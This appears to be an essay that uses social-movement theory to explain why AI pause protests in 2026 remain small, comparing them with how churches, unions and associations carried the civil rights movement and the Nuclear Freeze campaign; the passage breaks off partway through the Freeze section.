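# Why AI pause protest has lacked the churches, unions and associations that carried earlier mass movements

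## Mobilizing structures and the small size of AI pause protests

An AI pause, or freeze, is a halt to developing more capable frontier AI, usually until governments or companies have met stated conditions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems. A pause would stop them from building the next generation, but people could keep using the current one.

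Campaigners for an AI pause differ over what should happen before work resumes. PauseAI, a protest group with national branches, wants a moratorium until verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls exist (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Its British branch has spent three years asking the government to forbid companies to develop the next generation of AI (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit, started in August 2026, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and labor unions. Protesters at its October rallies asked for a pause so that the public and Congress could write rules for the technology (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). The sign-up page for those rallies, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze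 AI*, links to the announcement of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Some heads of AI companies also want a slowdown, which is a weaker demand than a halt, so that regulation can catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

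Few of the many people who worry about AI march about it. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow". The country has more than 250 million adults, so if one in ten thousand of those who think AI is developing too fast went to a march, about 16,000 people would be there.

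AI pause protests have remained small. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen outside a technology conference on September 17. About as many stood outside OpenAI's office on October 20, during a national walkout for a freeze, backed by a nurses' union and some twenty advocacy groups. Dozens of students walked out the same day at SUNY Purchase, a state college near New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). The highest figure is around 1,000, for a November 21 rally that PauseAI described as its largest yet. Mills, who reports that figure, doesn't name the city or say who did the counting, so it could be off by a good deal. Hundreds marched through London on December 5, but for a related cause rather than a pause. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against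 the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, describes a protest against AI's hold over ordinary people's lives, whose organizers wanted state controls on AI and data centres.

Foot reported that in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and of researchers who feared human extinction, tens of thousands of people joined Pause AI UK's campaign within days. These sign-ups have not led to protests of anything like the same size.

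Some of the gap comes from the poll question, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want it slowed but not halted. Most Americans took that position in another September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The October counts also understate the day's total turnout, since activists rallied in 50 cities and campuses. But even 50 crowds of two dozen would total only 1,200 people.

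Most sympathizers in any movement stay at home. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed 114 people before and after a major peace demonstration in the Netherlands in the early 1980s. About a quarter rejected its goals, nearly three-quarters were potential participants, and 4% went. In a sample that small, 4% is a handful of people, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude. A movement can fill a capital's streets with a few percent of its sympathizers, but pause groups have not come near that share.

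### Why organization might be the scarce part

Into the 1970s, the leading American accounts of protest began with grievance. They held that people suffer some strain or deprivation, come to share a belief about its cause, and then act. McCarthy and Zald (1977) doubted this in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were, or felt, and whether they joined in collective action. If grievance does not predict protest, some other factor must determine which grievances lead to it.

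McCarthy and Zald's resource mobilization theory holds that grievances are common but organization is scarce. Protest takes money and labor, and someone has to gather both. Quoting the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to support a movement, provided it is well organized and has the power and resources of some established elite group.

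Part of the reasoning goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. Everyone benefits from what a movement wins, including people who did nothing. If a pause made AI safer, people who didn't march would benefit too. Few people will therefore campaign on their own initiative unless someone makes it easier or rewards them for it.

McCarthy and Zald's best illustration is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. Old people no doubt needed money for doctors, but that need did not lead them to form pressure groups. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, brought them together after the bill was already before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their care. The grievance was old by then, but turning it into a campaign took an organisation with money and staff.

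McCarthy and Zald's theory is partial, as they acknowledged. It draws mostly on American movements of the left and takes the supply of discontent as given. That assumption is risky for AI, because it is disputed whether enough people are discontented, or discontented enough. But they also define a social movement as a set of preferences for change, separate from the organizations that pursue those preferences. A large movement can therefore exist with almost no organization behind it, which may be roughly the condition of public unease about AI in 2026. They also expected populations with dense internal organization to be more likely than others to produce organized campaigns.

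McAdam, McCarthy and Zald (1996), in their *Introduction* to a volume of comparative studies, treated political opportunities, framing and mobilizing structures as the three things to examine in any movement. Framing is the work of persuading people to see a situation as a problem they can act on. A mobilizing structure is any organization or network, formal or informal, through which people join in collective action. Examples include a union branch, a circle of friends in a dormitory, and the black churches of the American South that carried much of the civil rights movement.

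The definition covers the local chapters that PauseAI has built. Pause protest has mostly lacked organizations that existed before the movement and whose members joined them for other reasons.

### What an existing organization supplies

Suppose a pause group wants a crowd in a state capital on a Saturday, and it approaches a church of 300 members.

To win a church's support, campaigners need to persuade its minister and perhaps half a dozen committee members. Those few can then reach the whole congregation within a week, from the pulpit and through the newsletter, at almost no cost. Members hear the request from someone they know, among people they trust. This helps with a claim as strange as the one that AI is dangerous, because a doubtful member can ask her neighbour in the pew what he thinks. The church also has a hall where members can debate the claim and meet again afterwards, and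 a treasurer who can pay for a bus. By the Saturday of the protest, members feel pressure to go because their friends have signed up and will notice on Sunday who was missing.

That last item is an answer to Olson. People go to church for company, standing and a sense of duty, as well as for God. If the congregation comes to see the march as something its members do, marching brings the same rewards, and the campaigners do not have to invent new ones. A stranger on a mailing list may care more about AI than anybody in the church does, but nobody will know if she deletes the message.

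Bloc recruitment means bringing people into a movement in groups, through an organization they already belong to. Usually most of the organization's members will not join. *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* credits the idea to the sociologist Anthony Oberschall, who introduced it in the early 1970s. Recruiting this way saves effort because it builds on trust, obligations and routines that the members have already established.

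The evidence that personal ties draw people into movements is fairly good. In 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson reviewed nine studies of recruitment, and in eight of them earlier contact with a member was the largest source of recruits. But evidence that people recruit their friends does not establish the larger claim that organizations bring in their members as a group.

*Patterns of Movement Recruitment* traces to the sociology of religion a rival view that people with few ties are easier to recruit, because nobody around them discourages them from joining. A good deal of research on the Hare Krishna movement fits this view, finding that most recruits had few competing attachments. The two views may suit different tasks.

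A sect that demands a convert's whole life may recruit best among people with no close ties, but a march takes only an afternoon. The rival view is still relevant to pause campaigners, because ties can hold people back as well as bring them out. A congregation whose minister dislikes the idea of a pause may be harder to recruit from than 300 strangers.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose fifty congregations of 300 members each agree to support a march, and all 15,000 members are asked to attend. If 5% do, 750 people march. If a pause group emails 10,000 strangers who once signed a petition and 1% attend, 100 people march.

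The church crowd is seven and a half times as large, mainly because a larger share of the people asked attend. The congregations have one and a half times as many members as the list has names, but their attendance rate is five times as high. If both rates were 1%, the crowds would be 150 and 100, and the difference would hardly justify visiting fifty ministers. The pause group would need a list of 75,000 names to match 750 marchers at a 1% rate.

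The example's conclusion depends on its assumption that members turn out at several times the rate of strangers. That assumption may be wrong, because the people on the list have at least shown an interest in AI, while the churchgoers joined for other reasons, and 5% is a higher turnout than Klandermans and Oegema found at a major demonstration.

The example also assumes that all fifty congregations agreed. At 5%, each one yields 15 marchers, so the campaigners need seven congregations to overtake the mailing list. Sociologists interested in organizations therefore first face the problem of issue adoption, an established organization's decision to make a new demand part of its own programme.

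### The claim and its rivals

A testable version of the claim is that AI pause protests have stayed small largely because few established membership organizations have adopted the demand for a pause. If so, when such organizations do adopt it and commit staff, money and members, protests should draw several times as many people as when pause groups organize alone among a similarly worried public.

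An organization's public endorsement of a demand is not enough to test this claim, because a union can put its name on a poster without asking any members to come. The turnout of two dozen people outside OpenAI, on a day with a long list of partners, is strong evidence against the claim only if those partners had made a serious effort to bring their members.

The rival explanations for the protests' small size are that too few people want a pause badly enough to march for it, that no event has yet been shocking enough to make them march, and that pause groups have organized poorly. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* makes points close to the first two.

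The claim that AI pause protests are small because they lack the backing of churches and unions is wrong if those organizations put substantial resources into a pause and the protests still draw only dozens of people. It is also doubtful if the big movements of the past recruited most people individually, and churches and unions joined only after the crowds had formed.

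## 1955–1965: churches, colleges and local associations in the civil rights movement

The American civil rights movement is the usual example of churches carrying a mass protest. Between 1955 and 1965, black Southerners boycotted buses, sat in at lunch counters and marched against Jim Crow, the laws and customs that kept the races apart. Morris (1999), in *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement*, credited this mass nonviolent action with bringing down Jim Crow. The movement is less clear evidence for bloc recruitment than its reputation suggests, because in its most famous boycott the crowds acted partly ahead of the churches.

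### Four days in Montgomery

The first ten seats on buses in Montgomery, Alabama, were reserved for white riders. About three-quarters of the passengers were black, and drivers could make them stand beside empty seats or give up their own.

In May 1954 Jo Ann Robinson, an English teacher at the all-black Alabama State College, warned Montgomery's mayor that a bus boycott was possible. She was president of the Women's Political Council, a civic group of black professional women, most of them teachers. By 1955 it had over 200 members in three neighborhood chapters, according to the King Institute's *Women's Political Council (WPC) of Montgomery*. Robinson's letter mentioned talk of a boycott among 25 or more local organizations. That was optimistic, since she found only modest interest and put the idea aside, as Garrow (1985) recounts in *The Origins of the Montgomery Bus Boycott*.

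Montgomery police arrested two black teenagers in 1955 for refusing to give up their bus seats, Claudette Colvin in March and Mary Louise Smith in October, and no boycott followed. On December 1, they arrested Rosa Parks. She was secretary of the local branch of the NAACP, then the strongest civil rights organization in the country, and much of black Montgomery knew and respected her. The grievance and the organizations had already existed in March, but in Parks activists had a defendant they expected the whole community to support.

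Robinson heard the news that evening and telephoned E. D. Nixon, a railway porter and union man who had once led the NAACP branch. They agreed to call a one-day boycott for Monday. Overnight Robinson and a colleague printed thousands of leaflets on the college's duplicating machine, and on Friday she and two students drove bundles to helpers across the city. Nixon began telephoning ministers at five in the morning.

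The NAACP branch did little as a body in the first days. Nixon (1979) recalled in *Interview for Eyes on the Prize Documentary* that the branch's president wanted to write to the national office for consent. Nixon said he replied that they would have to form another organization. He told this story 24 years later and liked to stress his own part, so he may have tidied the details. But the branch had already brought useful people together. In August 1955, Parks (1955) recorded in *Montgomery, Alabama NAACP Minutes* that a new pastor, Martin Luther King Jr., had joined its executive committee.

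Ministers joined the Montgomery bus boycott after the leaflets calling for it had gone out. "The ministers didn't know anything about those leaflets until they appeared," the lawyer Fred Gray said later. Garrow writes that Robinson and Nixon wanted it that way because a boycott already under way would cut short any argument about whether the time was right. Several ministers happened to be meeting at a church on Friday morning, and Robinson left some leaflets there. The ministers decided to lead the boycott after one of them asked around and learned that the congregations meant to stay off the buses "with or without their ministers' leadership", as Robinson put it in *The Montgomery Bus Boycott and the Women Who Started It*.

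That evening more than a hundred ministers and club officers met at King's church and set up committees. Newspapers, radio and television reported the story over the weekend, and Nixon asked ministers to read the Sunday article to their congregations and announce a mass meeting for Monday night. He thought that without the article, fewer than a third as many people would have come.

On Monday 90% of black residents stayed off the buses, according to Stanford's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*. That afternoon eighteen people met at a church and founded the Montgomery Improvement Association to run the protest, with King as president. Some wanted to keep their names out of the protest, but Nixon scolded them until they gave way. That night several thousand people came to Holt Street Baptist Church and voted to continue the boycott. Robinson estimated the crowd at 6,000, the press at 4,500 and Nixon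 at 7,000 or more.

Robinson thought the ministers were catching up with their congregations, which counts against the idea that the churches created the first day's protest. But people still learned of it through organizations rather than joining one by one. They heard first through the chapters of an established association, then through news reports and pulpits. The Women's Political Council had less than half a percent as many members as the 45,000 black residents one minister claimed for the boycott that night, but it had a plan and a way to distribute it by lunchtime.

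Montgomery's churches took up the bus boycott in one weekend because their members already rode the buses and hated how drivers treated them. A campaigner who asks a congregation to back an AI pause has to convince its members that they have a grievance, as well as propose a plan.

### Thirteen months of car pools and collections

The churches mattered most in providing transport during long bus boycotts. Leaflets and a good reason are enough for a one-day boycott, but one that lasts a year needs a way for cooks and cleaners to get across the city every morning.

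When the city began penalizing black taxi drivers who helped the boycotters, the Improvement Association organized a car pool of about 300 cars. Rufus Lewis, who first ran it, testified at King's trial that it had some 43 pick-up and dispatch stations (Walton, 1956, *The Walking City, A History of the Montgomery Boycott*). Many of the stations were churches. Churches also bought station wagons for the pool, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit in Montgomery. The encyclopedia entry *Montgomery Improvement Association* calls the car pool perhaps the association's most important achievement, since the boycott would soon have weakened without it.

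The boycotters held mass meetings on Mondays and Thursdays, moving from church to church. People sang, heard Scripture and committee reports, and listened to a different minister each time. The leaders also read out income and spending, and the audience voted to approve the payments. The routine resembled a church's annual meeting, so the boycotters did not have to learn it.

King testified that the boycott cost about $3,500 a week. The first night's collection came to $2,000 by Robinson's account and a little over $700 by Nixon's. Two groups of women who sold cakes and pies competed to bring in the larger sum each Monday, and Nixon remembered one of them delivering $100 a week. That was good for morale but covered about 3% of the weekly cost. Much of the money came from outside. Robinson edited a newsletter for supporters across the country and abroad, who sent back thousands of dollars,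 some of it through other churches. By her account, these larger gifts paid for station wagons, gasoline and repairs. The local congregations paid for part of the boycott through regular collections, and they gave outside donors people they could trust and an address to send money to.

The authorities tried to break the organization. In February 1956 deputies arrested 93 people under a state law against boycotts, 24 of them ministers, by Walton's count. A court convicted King. In November city officials went to court to stop the car pool, and the boycotters managed without one for the last month. By then habit and commitment were enough to sustain the boycott, but one month doesn't show that they would have been enough for the whole year.

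The churches kept the mass boycott going for over a year, but the city never gave in. The boycott ended on December 20, 1956, after the Supreme Court had struck down segregated bus seating in a separate lawsuit.

### How the institutions grew

Doug McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) explains why such institutions were available in the 1950s but not a generation earlier. As the cotton economy shrank, black Southerners left the plantations for the cities. City workers had a little more freedom to join organizations than sharecroppers, whose landlords could evict them for it. City congregations were larger and could pay a full-time minister. Black colleges and NAACP branches grew too. McAdam held that, besides organization, a movement needed national politics to become less hostile and people to come to believe that protest could work.

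Aldon Morris gave a related account in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984). He argued that protest comes from organizers working through an oppressed group's "indigenous base", meaning its existing institutions, leaders, money and communication networks, along with its music and oratory (passage reproduced in *Aldon Morris on the Civil Rights movement*, 2023). The black church is central to this base. Morris called towns that had both activist churches and protest organizations "local movement centers". Oliver's *lecture/reading notes for Social Movements classes* (2014) identify the same rapid growth of Southern cities between 1940 and 1960 as part of his explanation.

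Yet these institutions existed for years without producing much protest. Beyerlein and Andrews (2011) note that protest levels remained fairly low until 1960, five years after the Montgomery bus boycott began. Strong churches may have been necessary for mass protest, but something else had to trigger it.

### Were the 1960 sit-ins spontaneous?

On February 1, 1960, four first-year students from a black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter that refused to serve them. They came back with more students on the following days. Within two months students had held sit-ins in every Southern state except Mississippi.

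Morris argued in a 1981 article that the sit-ins "grew out of pre-existing institutions and organizational forms", although students and reporters had described them as a fever that nobody planned. He pointed out that activists had already tried the tactic in several Southern cities during the 1950s. Ministers knew one another through the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the network of activist clergy that came out of the Montgomery boycott. When the Greensboro sit-in began, they telephoned colleagues elsewhere and opened their churches for training. Morris concluded that the sit-ins were mostly the work of "movement churches", more than of the campuses.

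Lewis Killian and Anthony Oberschall thought Aldon Morris had given established leaders too much credit for the sit-ins and played down their quarrels with the students. Interviews could not settle the dispute. Protesters in 1960 had reason to deny outside help, because white officials blamed the protests on agitators, and leaders had reason to claim they had organized the sit-ins once these had succeeded. Researchers had also studied only cities where sit-ins happened, so they could not show why most cities had none.

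Andrews and Biggs compared the two in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006). They followed all 334 Southern cities with at least 10,000 people and at least 1,000 black residents from February 1 to April 14, 1960. Sit-ins occurred in 66 of them. They used event-history analysis, counting each day in each city as a separate observation until the city had its first sit-in. Across nearly 19,000 of these city-days, they asked what raised the chance that a city would have its first sit-in that day.

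They could then use the model to estimate the effect of each influence with the others held constant, which matters because big cities tend to have more students, more NAACP members and more newspapers. The table gives their estimates for a typical city, with an NAACP branch but no other movement organization, on a day late in the week, when sit-ins were most common.

| Typical city, changed in one respect | Estimated chance of a first sit-in that day |
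|---|---|
| No change | 0.22% |
| An SCLC affiliate | 0.43% (not statistically significant) |
| An NAACP college chapter | 0.48% |
| A chapter of CORE | 0.64% |
| 425 black college students instead of 16 | 1.97% |

The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) was a small group that had used sit-ins since 1943. In 1959 its income was 7% of the NAACP's. Its chapter in Tallahassee, Florida, which held that city's first sit-ins, had 18 dues-paying members. The number of NAACP members in a city made no detectable difference to whether sit-ins happened there. Andrews and Biggs concluded that a small cadre of committed activists ready to act mattered, but a mass membership did not.

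Andrews and Biggs used college sports as a stand-in for personal networks. Students at colleges in the same athletic association competed and visited each other's campuses, which should have spread both news and rivalry. The sit-ins did not follow these ties. Andrews and Biggs also found no protester, in contemporary accounts or later interviews, who had learned of a sit-in elsewhere from someone he or she knew. The sit-ins did follow newspaper circulation. When a sit-in began in a city whose paper circulated in another city, the odds of a first sit-in there nearly tripled over the next three days, on top of the effect of distance. In Atlanta, Lonnie King read about Greensboro in a black newspaper and took the article to a fellow student, Julian Bond, and the two went on to lead the city's sit-ins.

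Morris was partly right, since groups of activists did make sit-ins more likely. Andrews and Biggs estimated that Greensboro was the third most likely of 334 cities to have a sit-in on February 1, behind Tallahassee and Durham, where activists had already tried the tactic. Organizations also supplied bail, lawyers and training once a campaign had started.

The evidence gives less support to Morris's account of ministers spreading the protest from city to city. The best predictor of whether a city had a sit-in was its number of black college students. NAACP Youth Councils, which Morris credited with a leading part alongside the SCLC, had no detectable effect, and at least 146 of the 206 cities with an NAACP branch had no sit-in. Outside organizers mostly arrived after the students had begun, and a CORE field secretary said, "we were not leaders; we were followers". In Nashville, the minister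 James Lawson had spent months training a small group in nonviolence, but he and a colleague tried to get the students to wait.

Andrews and Biggs acknowledge that only 12 cities had a CORE chapter, too few to establish that CORE did more than the SCLC. Their only measure of churches was the SCLC's affiliates, so their data would miss an activist congregation outside that network. They also explained where sit-ins began, not how many people came. John Lewis, then a student in Nashville, recalled that only 5 to 10% of the people who turned up at the church in the week before the city's first sit-in had any training in nonviolence, and that the rest were simply ready to go.

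Friends and classmates probably mattered within each city, even though they did not spread the idea between cities. Andrews and Biggs suggest that a few student leaders heard the news and then recruited the people around them. Recruiting is easy on a campus because students live close together and have no employer who can sack them.

### The case against formal organization

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward were much more critical of organizations in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They argued that poor people have few resources to lobby with but can refuse to cooperate. When enough of them stop working, stop paying or block a business, the authorities may concede something to restore order. Such moments are rare and short. In their view, organizers who use them to sign up members waste poor people's one source of power. The organizations they build then need money and official goodwill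 to survive, so they grow cautious about disruption.

Much of the evidence fits Piven and Cloward's view that formal organizations restrain disruption. The president of the NAACP's Montgomery branch wanted permission before backing the bus boycott. The national NAACP initially opposed the sit-ins that its own youth groups held in Oklahoma and Kansas in 1958. In 1960, a large NAACP membership in a city did not make sit-ins there more likely, and the national organization did not endorse a boycott of the stores until mid-March. The sit-ins were disruptive, and in many cities they forced white leaders to negotiate. Morris agreed with Piven and Cloward that disruption won concessions, but disagreed about where it came from.

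His reply is strongest on Montgomery. Refusing to ride the buses was the kind of withdrawal that Piven and Cloward recommended, and it lasted thirteen months because a formal association with a treasurer, committees and a payroll of four kept people moving. The sit-ins also support his reply, since CORE and the NAACP's college chapters were formal organizations too, and the chapters' members acted without waiting for headquarters. Although the national NAACP partly held protest back, it also sent its youth secretary to North Carolina within two weeks and paid legal costs.

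Piven and Cloward seem right that big membership organizations are unlikely to start protests. They go too far if they mean that organization in general dampens protest. Small groups started the protests of 1955 and 1960, and larger institutions then gave them halls and money and helped them keep going.

Disruption also depends on protesters having something to withhold. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, found that desegregation in the 334 cities was more likely where opposition was weak and black customers had economic leverage. In Montgomery, the bus company lost most of its passengers to the boycott. AI pause campaigners have no obvious source of similar leverage unless the people who build AI or use it heavily join them.

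Organizations fed the protests and also grew out of them. Ella Baker of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference brought student protest leaders together at Easter 1960, and they formed the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. In 1963 alone, 930 demonstrations took place in 115 Southern cities, and police made more than 20,000 arrests.

### Why some churches joined and others did not

Black churches did not act as one, and many congregations stayed out of the movement. In early 1960 the SCLC had an affiliate or a board member in only 34 of the 334 cities that Andrews and Biggs studied. Even where it was present, it sometimes did little. In New Orleans a leading minister sat on its board, but students at Dillard University held no sit-ins that spring because the college threatened to expel them. Joseph H. Jackson, president of the National Baptist Convention, disowned a proposed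 one-hour work stoppage in support of Montgomery and said the Baptists were "interested in prayer only". In 1961 ministers close to King left to form a rival convention.

A black minister usually drew his salary from his congregation, so no white employer could dismiss him. The women who began the Montgomery boycott had no such protection. Most worked for the state or the city, and they kept their authorship of the leaflets secret well into the 1960s. Investigations at the college eventually led Robinson and several others to resign. But ministers still depended on their members' wages, and a congregation of maids and laborers could lose the income that supported its church. Andrews and Biggs found that sit-ins were less likely where more black men did unskilled work, with the odds falling by about 5% for each additional percentage point.

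Pastors who were formally independent did not always stay independent. E. D. Nixon described how white officials would win over a promising new pastor by praising his church and buying him a suit, after which "his mouth is closed forever". Nixon wanted King partly because King had not been in town long enough for that to happen. Rosa Parks gave a similar reason for choosing King, that he had not had time to make strong friends or enemies. Danger kept others away from the boycott, and attackers bombed King's and Nixon's houses within weeks of its start.

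Baptist congregations also govern themselves. A pastor with his members' support could commit the church that same Sunday, whatever Jackson thought, while the NAACP branch president felt he had to ask the national office in New York. Local bodies that could decide for themselves were therefore more useful to a campaign that had to act quickly.

Church members also pushed their ministers to join. Robinson believed that Montgomery's ministers would have lost worshippers if they had held back in December 1955, because their congregations had already made up their minds. She admired the ministers and credited them with the boycott's success, so her account of their late start is more believable than a rival's would be. All these explanations rest heavily on participants' memories, and they account better for why willing ministers joined than for why others refused.

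In *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* (2006), Michael Biggs analyzed interviews from 1962 with 255 students at Southern black colleges. Students who went to church often were less likely to have joined a sit-in, while those who had activist ministers around them were more likely to have done so. Belonging to a church did not by itself lead students to protest, and it may have discouraged some.

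## 1979–1984: how the Nuclear Freeze enlisted churches, town meetings and professional groups

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign is a closer precedent for an AI pause than the civil rights movement. Its supporters wanted to halt a technology because of what it might do later, and most had never been harmed by it. They called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Less than four years after the researcher Randall Forsberg first proposed this to peace activists, up to a million people had rallied in New York, voters in nine states had backed a freeze, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution for one.

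### Forsberg's Call and Kehler's ballot question

Relations between the superpowers worsened in 1979. In December NATO decided to put new missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Senate then failed to ratify the SALT II arms control treaty. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) describes how veterans of the civil rights and Vietnam protests came together against the arms race with people who had campaigned to "Ban the Bomb" since the 1950s and newer opponents of nuclear power. Many experienced activists were therefore available before they had a shared demand.

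Forsberg was studying for a doctorate in arms control at MIT and had given talks to peace groups since 1975. In December 1979 she addressed the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large antinuclear organization. Its main backers were the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. All three already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviets did. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support them if they asked both countries to stop. Wittner's source was Forsberg's own account twenty years later, but polls in the 1980s supported her claim.

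The three groups and Forsberg's own small institute published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. She and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for the years to 1984. Campaigners would first win over the peace organizations, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and finally take the issue into elections.

The first victory came from outside this plan. Randy Kehler, a former schoolteacher who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, worked at the Traprock Peace Center in western Massachusetts. Maar recounts in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that Kehler began organizing in January 1980, three months before the Call appeared, to put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts. Over the next nine months, he and other local activists collected more than 12,000 signatures. The movement's leaders were dismayed, because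 losing the first vote could have put an end to the idea.

In November 1980 the freeze won by 59% to 41%, with majorities in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. It passed in 30 of the 33 towns carried that day by Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* dates wide support for the proposal from that vote. Until then Forsberg's booklet had attracted little attention.

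Kehler had taken his idea from Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican who proposed a freeze during the SALT II debate in 1979. Hatfield's former aide Wes Granberg-Michaelson had become managing editor of a Christian magazine, later called Sojourners, and its co-founder Jim Wallis told Kehler about the proposal. Sociologists use the term "brokers" for people like these, who are trusted in two organizations or communities and connect them. This account comes from Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let's Do It Again*, and Sojourners has reason to emphasize its own role, but Maar also traces Kehler's campaign to Hatfield's amendment.

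Forsberg was also a broker between arms control experts and pacifists, two groups with little reason to listen to each other. She had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and could talk to the experts, and the pacifists trusted her.

After the Massachusetts vote, the idea of a freeze spread through print as well as through acquaintances, much as the sit-ins had. Jo and Nick Seidita read about the vote in The Nation in December 1980 and began organizing for a freeze among California's Unitarian Universalists.

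### Taking resolutions to organizations from the inside

In March 1981 activists met at Georgetown University in Washington to found a national campaign. They chose Kehler as coordinator and gave him a small staff and a committee of state and local organizers. Most of the organizers were pacifists or longtime critics of the military, and they wanted the campaign to look like the rest of the country. They therefore turned down offers from several East Coast peace groups to house the campaign and opened a national clearinghouse in St. Louis.

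Activists' main method was to take freeze resolutions to organizations they already belonged to, and to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* reports that the conventions of denominations, unions and professional associations almost always passed the resolutions activists brought them. A Lutheran nurse, for example, could present the same resolution to her congregation and her professional association as a member of both. She would be in a much easier position than a pause campaigner who phones a minister she has never met.

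The wording of the Freeze proposal helped it win support. Local petitioners asked mainly for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and on the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them, according to the text reproduced in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a critical Heritage Foundation report. Forsberg told Time that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

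Because the freeze would bind both sides, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted to disarm America while the Soviets kept arming. It also required neither side to give up weapons it already had. Anyone could understand a freeze on all nuclear weapons, whereas earlier campaigns had often opposed a single missile or bomber, and their supporters had to argue about its range and accuracy with people who knew more than they did.

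*Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article in Scientific American, also made a technical case for a complete halt. It argued that satellites and inspectors could verify a freeze only if it covered production, testing and deployment together. Inspectors have to count missiles if a treaty allows a country 200 new ones, whereas any new missile would violate a complete ban.

Local bodies could also endorse a freeze easily. Residents of many New England towns already met once a year to settle the budget and other local business, so campaigners did not have to gather an audience. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a U.S.-Soviet freeze. Each vote gave local newspapers a story and the town's congressman a reason to pay attention. By late that month, Time had counted freeze resolutions from 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures.

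### What the churches, doctors and unions brought

Religious bodies were the largest group of established organizations to take up the freeze. Besides the National Council of Churches, Wittner lists the Presbyterians, Methodists, Episcopalians, Lutherans and the Synagogue Council of America among the freeze's supporters. Protestant churches mostly joined by passing resolutions. Some went further than the campaign, including two Lutheran denominations that called for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Politics Outdoors (2026) also describes local freeze groups that met in churches and neighborhoods, which were probably more useful than convention votes for getting people to demonstrations.

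The Catholic bishops moved slowly. In September 1981, twelve bishops in Texas condemned the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill people with radiation while sparing property. In November 1982, 276 bishops met in Washington to debate a draft pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, and the final version, *The Challenge of Peace*, was published in 1983. The bishops never formally endorsed the freeze (Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*), but they called on the United States and the Soviet Union to agree immediately to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons, in wording that matched Forsberg's Call.

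The Catholic bishops needed well over a year to take a position, whereas a Baptist pastor in Montgomery could commit his church in a weekend. When the bishops spoke, the White House took them seriously. Reagan had won the Catholic vote by one point in 1980 and needed it again. His officials lobbied Catholic audiences and tried to get the pope to restrain the American bishops. An anonymous memo circulating in the administration recommended using the issue of abortion to divide the bishops from their supporters.

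Churches gave the campaign respectability, which it needed. Reagan said in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to start the movement, although the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. Support from churches such as the Methodists made the charge of Soviet manipulation harder to believe. The best evidence of the churches' importance is a private memo written in April 1982 by Red Cavaney, an official in the Reagan White House, which opposed the freeze. Cavaney, who had no reason to flatter activist clergy and churchgoers, wrote that they would lend the movement a moral weight "critical to the success of the grassroots effort".

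Evangelical leaders were divided. Billy Graham spoke against the arms race, and people around Sojourners had helped spread the freeze idea. Jerry Falwell, who led the conservative Moral Majority, ran newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks" in March 1982. Yet a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one. Even with an organization, money and a television audience, Falwell could not persuade most evangelicals to oppose it. An AI pause group that wins over a church's leaders may likewise fail to win over its members.

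Doctors joined the freeze campaign mainly through Physicians for Social Responsibility, a dormant organization that Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician, helped revive. With the Union of Concerned Scientists, it warned the public about what a nuclear war would do. Doctors could talk about burns and radiation with an authority that pacifists lacked, without needing to know much about missiles. Other professional bodies followed, including the American Nurses Association, the American Public Health Association and the American Association of School Administrators. Many of the hundreds of national organizations that endorsed the freeze had never taken a position on defense before.

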